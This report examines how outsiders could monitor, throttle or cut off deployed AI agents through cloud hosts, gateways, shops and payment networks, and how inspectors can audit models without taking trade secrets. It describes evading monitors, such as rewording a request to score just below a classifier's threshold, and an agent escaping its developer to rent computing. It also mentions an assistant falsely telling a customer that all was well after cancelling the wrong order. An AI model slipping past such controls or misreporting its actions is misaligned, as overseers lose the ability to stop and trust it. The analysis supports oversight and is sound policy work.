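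Card networks face a similar trick when criminals test huge numbers of possible card numbers to find the ones that work. The criminals can spread the attempts over many shops, so each shop might notice only a few odd refusals, but Visa can see the whole pattern. Visa also counts these attempts separately and acts against a merchant that has at least 300,000 in a month, if they make up at least 20% of its requests. AI developers have no such shared view, but they could build a partial one by comparing account details, network addresses, patterns of behaviour and hashes of prompts. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* takes this list from a proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

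AI companies have been slow to cooperate. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans to share information about distillation through the Forum, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Two months later the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that members had to be cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. He blamed concerns about antitrust law. By mid-September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

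Banks have had a clearer legal basis for warnings since 2001, under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act. If a bank notices that a customer collects dozens of small transfers and sends the money straight to an account at another bank, it can ask that bank what it knows about the account. Both banks must have registered with the US Treasury, and they must suspect, but need not prove, that the activity may involve money laundering or terrorist financing. If they follow the rules on confidentiality and use, their customers cannot successfully sue them for sharing the information. Neither bank has to answer, so the scheme depends on its members' willingness to share.

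A bill before Congress, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would give AI companies some comparable protection. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced it in July 2026 with two members of the House.

| | Forum agreement | Section 314(b) | Proposed AI act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may share | Six member companies | Registered banks and other financial firms | Any organisations outside the federal government |
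| Subject | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Suspected money laundering or terrorist financing | Six kinds of severe AI security risk |
| Permitted uses | Detection, safeguards, testing, research and similar safety work | Reporting a suspect, or deciding whether to open or keep an account | Protecting against, investigating or reducing the risk |
| Legal protection | Only what existing law gives | Protection from lawsuits over the sharing | A defence against antitrust claims |

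Section 314(b) expressly lets a bank use a warning when deciding whether to keep a customer. The Forum's published list of permitted uses includes better detection of misuse but not refusing customers. Thousands of American banks can use section 314(b), while the Forum has only six members, none of them a start-up. An attacker blocked by all six could still go to SpaceXAI or a small developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading developers.

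### Could a warning break competition law?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Sharing a warning about a new jailbreak should pass this test easily. Agreeing to delay new models is far riskier, because courts could see it as companies jointly limiting supply, and they don't readily accept public safety as a justification.

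Companies have little official guidance on cases in between. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 and were still rewriting them in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company can ask the agencies about a particular plan, but the answer often takes months. Just Security reports that company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at a rival directly. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asks for clear guidance on what companies may share, especially about distillation.

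Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In April 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Some companies still feared private lawsuits and claims under state law, which a statement by federal agencies cannot prevent, so in December 2015 Congress passed a law to protect them. That law does not cover most risks from AI models. As of June 2026, political objections were holding up its long-term renewal, according to ArcaMax.

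The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would go further than the 2015 law. As well as protecting warnings, the bill would let companies agree to delay or limit an AI model if they first told the Justice Department which risk they wanted to reduce and how. Most of the opposition concerns this addition. The companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce that risk, and a court could still stop them if the delay was likely to increase the risks overall. A Just Security article argues that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, but people at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, wrote it.

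At one point in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). By the autumn, developers were asking for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse.

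Companies should not have to wait for the antitrust debate to end before warning each other about attackers. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts consulted rejected a formal exemption for agreements to slow down, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One expert pointed out that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that hurt competitors. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer who advises companies, argues that companies already have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

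The Supreme Court case *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925) supports Miller on warnings. Cement makers had told one another which builders were ordering more cement than their contracts allowed and which customers were late in paying. The Court found nothing illegal in this, because the companies had not agreed on what to do with the information and each remained free to sell to whomever it liked.

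Acquirers use Mastercard's list in roughly that way, at least on paper, and AI developers could do the same with a list of accounts that had attacked their models. They would face much more legal risk if they agreed to refuse everyone on the list. Even the new bill's rules on sharing information would not protect such an agreement, because they expressly exclude boycotts. A developer that received a warning would have to check the evidence and decide for itself. It would also be wise to give the customer a way to object, which merchants on Mastercard's list often lack.

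## Who outside the company could stop a running model?

In the coat example, five kinds of company could interrupt the bank's assistant by cutting off something it depends on.

| Who acts | What it sees | How fast it can act | What else might stop | What allows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The bank's account and, for some models, stored prompts and replies | Automatic limits work at once; a suspension may follow days of questions | Everything the bank runs on that account | Its terms of service |
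| Gateway | Every request, reply and tool call sent through it | Before the action happens | Nothing, if it blocks a single request | Its contract with the bank |
| Shop's website | Visits to its own pages | At once, if it recognises the agent | Other automated visitors | Control of its own servers, and its terms of use |
| Tool provider | Requests made with the bank's access key | Within minutes | Every conversation that uses the same key | Its terms for developers |
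| Bank or card network | The card, the shop, the price and sometimes a marker for agents | A second or two | The customer's own purchases, if it blocks the whole card | The card contract and network rules |

Either a gateway or the shop could have stopped the assistant from cancelling the stranger's order. A gateway would have received both the customer's details, which listed order 58241, and the request to cancel order 58214. A rule letting the assistant cancel only orders listed in those details would have blocked the request. The shop knew that order 58214 belonged to somebody else, so it could have refused to cancel it. A card network could not have stopped the cancellation, because cancelling an order requires no payment.

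*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models in use and found that technology for 15 of them is already on sale, including rate limits, output filters and restrictions on an agent's tools. They work best against ordinary users and when the deployer cooperates. The paper rated none of the 20 as adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

A cloud host's power to stop a model depends on what it sells. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) covers companies that rent out computers on which customers run their own software. Such a host can easily close an account, but it cannot single out one model without looking at the customer's code or data. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model itself, so it could block one customer's access to one model.

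A tool provider's power to intervene depends on how the deployer uses its access keys. If the deployer uses one key for all its customers, revoking it cuts everyone off from that tool. With a separate key for each session, the provider could cut off only the session that had gone wrong.

### Can a shop turn an agent away?

Amazon has tried to block Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, whose built-in assistant can shop for its user. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law.

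An appeals court threw out the order on 4 August because of how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's own computer, and its assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The court therefore concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). It left that ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

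The shop in the coat example might do better in court than Amazon did. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the result could change if an AI company's own servers contacted the website directly. The bank's software does contact the shop directly, so the shop would have a stronger argument that the bank had accessed its computers.

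Amazon can still set terms of use for its customers and try to block Perplexity's Comet assistant technically. But a block works only if the website recognises the agent, and Amazon complained that the assistant had not identified itself. Enforcing the terms could mean taking action against shoppers who use the assistant. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not liable.

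### Could payments be an off switch?

In September 2025, Peter Denton argued in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that people could control AI agents by granting them access to payments and withdrawing it if necessary. Denton works on payments at the Bank of England and wrote in a personal capacity on its staff blog.

Governments have tried to control AI through advanced chips because chips are easy to detect, count and withhold, and few companies make them. Denton argues that payments have the same advantages, since most of them pass through a small number of banks and networks. Money also makes an agent more capable, because it can hire people, advertise or rent computers to run copies of itself. Cutting off its payments would limit all of this, even if nobody knew where the agent was running. Denton suggests five possible measures:

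- registering every wallet that an agent controls;
- managing more closely the APIs that connect agents to financial services;
- restricting what agents can pay for, or capping the number or value of their payments;
- flagging unusual payments and passing them to someone who can investigate;
- preparing powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations.

People could still use their own money as freely as they do now, but agents would work under tighter limits. Governments could relax those limits if the fears proved exaggerated.

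The weakest part of the argument is Denton's claim that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers that OpenAI was already paying for, so declining a card payment would not have stopped them. A payment block would matter more if an agent had escaped its developer and needed to rent computers.

Cryptocurrency offers another way around the controls, because an agent can hold a wallet without a bank. Denton argues that most important goods and services still require ordinary money, so the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can act as checkpoints. He also expects large exchanges and issuers to dominate even decentralised networks. His argument is plausible for an agent that needs to pay a landlord or an employee. But an agent that earned cryptocurrency and spent it with a supplier that accepts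 it would never need to convert it.

Agents that use a person's own account are probably the most common difficulty. Denton mentions a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first. Registering agents' wallets helps little if the agent spends from its user's account. A rule requiring agents to get approval before spending more than $20 would have stopped the purchase only if the bank or shop could tell that an agent was making it.

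### What Visa and Mastercard require

The card networks are trying to make agents' payments recognisable. Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before letting it pay through its Agent Pay scheme, according to Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*. The agent pays with a token, a code that replaces the card number. PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people* quotes a Mastercard document as saying "only registered agents can transact", and says the tokens leave a record of which agent bought what.

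Visa vets AI companies through a process it calls "Know Your Agent". Visa's *Security and Trust* also describes a separate identifier for purchases that agents start, so that banks can apply different risk rules to them. It describes tokens that work for only one agent, with the cardholder's consent. With such a token, a bank should be able to cut off a misbehaving agent without cancelling the customer's card.

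These schemes put parts of Denton's first and fourth measures into practice, but as conditions of commercial programmes rather than law. An unregistered agent that types saved card details into a checkout page can still look like the cardholder. Visa acknowledges that banks still need better ways to verify agents and to settle who is liable when no person is present.

There may soon be too many payments for humans to review. In June 2026, Mastercard (2026) launched a service that lets agents pay one another continuously, including in tiny amounts. Its first partners include the cryptocurrency exchanges Coinbase and OKX, which somewhat supports Denton's prediction that agents using cryptocurrency will still depend on large companies.

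### Should cloud companies have to check their customers?

Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to do for AI what banks do against money laundering. The companies would verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing power, keep records, check what kind of work they were doing and restrict any who broke the rules. Billing and hardware data would probably show whether a customer was training a large model or running one for many users, without revealing the content.

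That would help enforce a law on reporting large training runs, but it would rarely reveal what a finished model was being used for. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses whether a host could look for unusual patterns of computing instead. Someone using AI to search software for security flaws might need an exceptional amount of computing, but according to the paper, this probably wouldn't stand out reliably.

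In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American hosts and their resellers to identify their foreign customers and anyone who owned at least 25% of such a customer (Fenwick, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*). Hosts would also have had to report when foreign customers trained certain large models.

The industry objected strongly to the rule. Trade associations wrote in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) that hosts do not have ready access to some of the information they would have to report, such as how customers train their models. Heim and colleagues mostly agree, since they think such details require access to code or data. The think tank ITIF warned in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the rule could create privacy risks and make American cloud companies less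 competitive. i2Coalition, which represents hosting companies, saw no evidence that the rule would work. But the software association BSA thought identity checks could help if they focused on the most capable models.

The proposal had not become law by March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and President Trump had by then revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions. Even strict checks would have had a gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer whom one host refuses can split the work among several others or move it abroad.

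The US has since imposed a narrower control through its export laws. It had treated remote use of cloud computers as outside those laws since 2009, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced AI chips if they know a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

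This rule depends on where the customer is based and how much computing it buys. It does not require AWS to stop an American bank's assistant from cancelling the wrong orders, or any other customer's agent from attacking a website.

### A thousand false alarms for every real one

Any company that blocks requests automatically will block some harmless ones. Suppose that a large host handles 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It would stop 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. The share of its blocks that were correct would be

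(100 × 0.99) / (100 × 0.99 + 99,999,900 × 0.001) ≈ 0.1%

If people checked every flag for two minutes, the host would need more than 400 reviewers working eight hours a day.

The detector is very accurate, but harmful requests are so rare that even a tiny error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alarms than correct detections. To make half its blocks correct, the host could cut the false alarm rate to about one in a million. It could also check fewer requests, or require a second detector to agree before blocking.

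| Method | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector on all 100 million requests | 99 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| One detector on a million risky actions that include all 100 harmful ones | 99 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| Two detectors on all requests, both of which must agree | 98 | About 100 | 50% |

The last row assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently. The real result would be worse, because a chemistry teacher's question that triggers one detector will often trigger the other too. Checking only risky actions seems more reliable, and it suits gateways, which can inspect payments or deletions and let ordinary conversation through. It fails if the conversation itself is harmful, such as when it contains instructions for making a weapon.

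Visa's *From bot to buyer* warns that shopping agents' purchases often resemble the patterns that older fraud systems block. For example, a legitimate agent's purchase of a coat in three seconds at two in the morning can look fraudulent.

### Small steps before large ones

False alarms do less damage if the first response is mild. Heim and colleagues suggest that a host could slow a customer's access or limit certain work while it investigates. Ansari describes similar steps at Anthropic, which can slow, suspend or end a customer's access. Anthropic allows 4,000 requests a minute on its fourth standard tier and 50 on its first, so moving a customer from the fourth to the first would lower a runaway agent's request limit by a factor of 80 without cutting it off.

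The right step also depends on whether the problem is an accident or an attack. If the bank's assistant seems about to cancel the wrong order, the software can ask the customer to confirm the order number. A fraudster would confirm a fraudulent payment, so a suspicious payment may need to wait until somebody else checks it. An hour's delay would hardly matter to someone buying a coat, but it could be dangerous for a hospital ordering medicine.

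Customers also need a way to challenge a block. In the EU, the Digital Services Act generally requires hosting companies to give reasons when they suspend a customer over illegal content or a breach of their terms. It requires an internal complaints system only from online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks. A bank suspended by its cloud company might therefore learn why but have no right to an internal appeal. The bank's own customers would be in a worse position, because they have no contract with the cloud company.

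To be useful, an appeal would need to be reviewed quickly by someone who did not make the original decision. The reasons given for the block would need to be specific enough for an honest customer to answer, though too much detail could teach an attacker how to avoid the detector. During the appeal, the company could keep low-risk functions running, such as letting the bank's assistant look up orders but not cancel them. Whether the bank could recover its losses from a wrongful block is a separate question.

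### Rivals and governments

A company that can block agents for safety reasons can also use that power to protect its profits. Perplexity said Amazon sued to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising, according to Jones Day. Amazon had argued that Perplexity's assistant might not choose the best price or product for a shopper. The appeals court found this evidence of harm comparatively weak and Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing, Cooley reports.

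In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) use an economic model to compare three ways of deciding who may use an agent. If websites decide, they can protect their systems, but people will invest less in agents that a website might shut out at any time. If users decide, agents' makers may spend too little on preventing harm to others. Under the third option, certification, a website would have to admit any agent that met set standards, such as keeping records, respecting rate limits and letting the user withdraw permission, but could refuse all others.

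Certification looks fairer than leaving the decision to either side, though the model's results are theoretical. Much would also depend on who ran the scheme, because the largest shops or card networks could write standards that favour themselves if they ran it.

Governments could misuse the same controls. Canada's government used emergency powers in February 2022 to have banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order, and a federal court later held that its use of those powers was unreasonable. Denton's proposal to prepare powers for cutting off agents would carry a similar risk, especially once people relied on agents to pay their rent. A law could reduce the risk by limiting the powers to defined emergencies, making each order expire after a few days and letting a judge review it. The EU's power to order a developer to withdraw a model at least follows a published procedure.

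### Models that nobody can call back

None of these companies can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The weights are ordinary files, and a copy can run without contacting the developer, so there is no account to close or key to revoke. Hugging Face could delete a model's page to prevent new downloads from there, but anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere.

Safeguards trained into the model don't solve the problem either, because fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further) can disable them, according to research Ansari cites. Controls outside the model can still work, because a shop can refuse a visit and a bank can decline a payment whichever model is responsible. But if someone runs the model at home, no host can suspend it. If the agent also uses its owner's browser and card, the shop and the bank may not notice that an agent is involved.

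## How can a company be inspected without losing its trade secrets?

Developers want to limit what inspectors see, citing the risks that a model's weights will leak and that a rival will learn how they trained it. A closed model whose weights leak effectively becomes an open-weight model, and its developer cannot retrieve the copies. Yet an inspector may need to see some of this confidential material, for instance to find out why the bank's assistant told a customer that all was well after cancelling a stranger's order.

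### What could an inspector carry away?

The weights are usually the most valuable trade secret. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can remove the model's safeguards and run it without paying for it. Training methods are valuable too, because a rival who knew them could build a similar model without repeating the company's failed experiments.

A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, may be short enough for an inspector to remember. An attacker who knew a safety threshold, the score at which a classifier blocks a request, could reword a request to stay below it, for example by scoring 0.79 when blocking began at 0.80. Anyone who tests an unreleased model learns what the company may launch next.

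McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, count even the size of the weights file as potentially sensitive, presumably because it shows roughly how big the model is.

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts about the risks of giving evaluators access. They list seven threats: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of its training, tampering, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after the work has ended. They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible result of these threats. The table shows where they rated the risk as high.

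| What the evaluator can reach | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Jailbreaks |
| Model internals, read only | Theft, accidental exposure |
| Model internals, with the power to change them | Tampering, jailbreaks, weaponisation, access that stays open |
| System prompts and settings | None |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
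| Connected tools | Access that stays open |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, access that stays open |

A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that an attack is likely. The ratings are expert judgements, which the team expects to revise as evidence comes in.

### What makes something a trade secret?

In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of the same year similarly protects information that is not generally known or easily accessible in the relevant trade and has commercial value because it is secret, if the holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

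A model's weights easily meet both tests. Its error rate on order numbers is more doubtful, because the bank can estimate that rate from the 200 requests it runs each night. Information that would only embarrass the company would probably not qualify, since its value has to come from being kept from people who could use it.

Neither law requires a company to keep a secret to itself. Developers share secrets with staff, contractors and cloud hosts under contracts that forbid passing them on, and these contracts help to show that the developer took reasonable measures to protect them. A developer can share secrets with an evaluator on the same terms. It loses protection if it tells people who have no duty of confidence, or if the secret becomes generally known. If an evaluator published its training methods, the developer could sue, but its rivals would still know them.

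### When a government demands the secret

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the main American case on what happens when the government obtains a trade secret. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register pesticides for sale. It objected when the law let the agency publish some of the data and use them to assess rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes property for public use. Whether the agency had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data.

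| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Could disclosure or use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company had marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | Limited protection, with the permitted uses and disclosures set out | No |

Even for the middle period, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not stop the agency from using the data.

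A law that told AI developers in advance which test results the government would publish, as a condition of selling a model, would therefore be fairly safe from legal challenge. Breaking a promise of secrecy could be expensive. The government also has to offer something in return for disclosure. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to disclose each brand's ingredients, because it could destroy the companies' secrets without giving them a benefit like Monsanto's. A developer would have a weaker claim against confidential inspection, which does much less damage to a secret's value than publication.

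Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. These rules should reassure a developer that an honest official will protect its secrets, but they offer much less reassurance that a hacker won't steal them from the official's computer.

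American law also protects some people who reveal secrets to the government without being ordered to. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person is not liable under trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer or an embedded evaluator could use this protection if she thought a developer had lied to a regulator. It would not cover telling a journalist, or reporting a dangerous practice that broke no law. It also does not expressly rule out a claim for breach of contract.

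### Who decides whether a secret outweighs a right?

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a trade secrets dispute involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions, but Dun & Bradstreet said a fuller explanation would reveal a trade secret.

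The Court held that the company had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, how it had used their data to reach the result. Giving the customer a complicated formula would be neither necessary nor enough. If a company claims that part of the explanation is secret, it must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. A national law cannot rule out disclosure in every case that involves a trade secret.

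Someone whom the bank's loan system automatically rejected could rely on this ruling. The stranger who lost his coat probably could not, because the ruling concerns automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on the person asking. It gives outside researchers no new right of access. But the procedure would suit other inspections, because the company that benefits from secrecy doesn't make the final decision about what stays secret.

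### Four ways to look without taking a copy

Confidentiality duties punish people who leak. Technical methods try to leave them with less to leak.

| Method | Main cost | Maturity | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure room | Travel, vetting and supervision | Well established | The inspector's discretion, and that the room contains the real records |
| Query system | Staff time to review programs | Trials with real company data since 2023 | That the data are genuine and complete |
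| Protected hardware | A little extra computing for ordinary tests, much more for studying internals | First used with real secrets on both sides in 2026 | The chip maker, the software and whoever has the machine |
| Cryptographic proof | Enormous amounts of computing | Too slow for routine use with large models | The mathematics, and that customers get the same model |

Secure rooms are the simplest of these methods. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes how the US government uses them for sensitive statistics. A vetted researcher enters a government building without electronics, works at a secure computer and leaves without her results. After a review, an employee runs her code and sends her the results. OpenAI's embedded evaluators work under a looser version of this arrangement, on the company's devices in its offices. The method is flexible because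 a person in the room can investigate unexpected findings, but she can also remember any secrets she reads.

### Sending a program instead of a person

In a query system, the auditor sends questions about the records without visiting the company or seeing the records themselves. OpenMined, a non-profit, builds PySyft, open-source software for this. Suppose the bank had bought its model directly from the developer, and an auditor wanted to know how often the model tried to cancel an order that was not in the customer's details.

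1. The developer loads its logs onto a server and gives the auditor fake logs in the same format.
2. She writes a program that compares the order numbers and counts the mismatches, and tests it on the fake logs.
3. The developer's staff read the program to check that it will return only the count.
4. If they approve it, the program runs on the real logs and the auditor receives an answer such as "2,013 out of 4,100,000".

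The review in step 3 matters because a program could hide a secret in its output. For example, a program that is supposed to return a million test scores might return a million model weights instead. Reviewers would also need to compare new requests with old ones, since several answers that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined.

In 2023, the video platform Dailymotion tried a system that let outside researchers analyse real viewing data without seeing it, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025). The researchers wanted to know whether the platform's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion approved their code, which ran on the data, and they found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos. The system also avoided the need for a long legal review.

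But Dailymotion could have refused the question, and a less honest company could have removed awkward records before loading the rest. If a developer regularly sends codes from a hash chain to an outsider, the auditor can at least check that nobody altered the logs after it sent them.

### Hardware that reports what it ran

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. If a developer sees the questions in a safety test, the questions may end up in its training data, which would make the model's next score unreliable. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong signs of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. A government may also have test questions about weapons that it cannot show to a company.

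Protected hardware can hide each side's secrets from the other by using trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor. A buyer could also use these environments to check which model a provider is running.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise that chip's signature.
2. When the machine starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts what is in its memory, so that the cloud company's staff would see only scrambled data.
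3. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the hashes. This signed report is called an attestation.
4. The developer and the evaluator each compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on. The report also has to include a random number they have just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old one.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends in its weights and the evaluator sends in her questions, both encrypted.
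6. The machine runs only the code that both have approved, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

The code may contain secrets its owner doesn't want the other side to read. One solution is to let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the machine can guarantee that those parts use only functions from an approved list. For example, a function that adds two tables of numbers can be on the list because it cannot send anything over the internet.

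### Two trials

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) tried this in 2024 with public stand-ins for their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, and the institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. The computation took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Some wanted a simple sign that all was well, like the padlock in a web browser.

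The trial showed that two organisations could jointly control a test, but not that either would trust the system with anything valuable, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges.

In 2026, Google let two outside organisations test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller closed models, by putting the model's weights into protected hardware on its own cloud. The auditing institute AVERI used unused prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. The prompts covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested for harmful content specific to Singapore. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and the hardware was meant to keep Google from seeing the prompts or replies.

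Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge several gaps. Google's model relied on in-house functions that the team could not replace with public ones in time, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or limit it to an approved list. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders also could not build an identical copy of the operating system from its published source, and Google's own service signed and checked the attestations.

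People usually trust protected hardware because the chip maker and the cloud company would have to conspire to defeat it. In this trial, the cloud company also owned the model, so the evaluators partly relied on the company they wanted to keep out. The next trial would be more convincing with a neutral cloud company and an independent checking service.

### How far can people trust the chip?

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing hardware makes attacks harder but is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who targets a particular user. Manufacturers do not promise protection against someone who physically tampers with the machine, and no suitable security certification existed when the agency wrote. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated a practical attack called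 TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between processors and memory, and recovered keys that could be used to forge attestations.

The hardware is still useful. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote a RAND report on protecting model weights, says the report strongly recommends it for models that need the most security. But the hardware works best as an extra safeguard when both sides already have some reason to trust whoever keeps the machine.

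The hardware slows an ordinary test by less than 5%, according to a figure from its maker, Nvidia, cited by Trask and colleagues. The slowdown is larger when inspectors study a model's internal activity. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain measured it at about 33% on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the protected environment, say this happens because the inspection tool makes the main processor send the graphics chips many small instructions instead of one recorded batch, and the machine has to encrypt this traffic.

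Most of the delay comes from the tool. On another model, a task that took 0.45 seconds in normal use took 1.57 seconds with the tool and 2.17 seconds with both the tool and the protection. Better software could probably remove some of this delay. Larger models have to run on many chips at once, and the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model's design.

The data that leaves the machine must also be limited, because a model's internal activity can reveal its design. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would give evaluators useful signals but not the weights, and would restrict how much data they could take out.

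### Proof without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information that makes it true. A developer could publish a code that commits it to one set of weights without disclosing them. When a tester sent a prompt, the developer would return the reply with a proof that those weights had produced it. The tester could check the proof without relying on a chip maker or cloud company.

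Producing the proof is the slow step. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude. If the factor were 1,000, a reply that normally took two seconds would take more than half an hour. That might be acceptable for a few spot checks but not for a test with 10,000 prompts. The proof would also not show whether the model was safe, or whether the developer used the same weights for customers who did not ask for proofs.

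### Is secrecy an excuse?

Beers and Toner argued in 2025 that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside researchers. That was too strong at the time, because their examples, Dailymotion's viewing data and the trial with GPT-2, did not put a valuable closed model at risk. Google's trial makes the claim much more convincing for tests that consist of prompts and replies. The claim is less convincing for an investigation of training, where the inspector may not know what to ask until she has read the documents.

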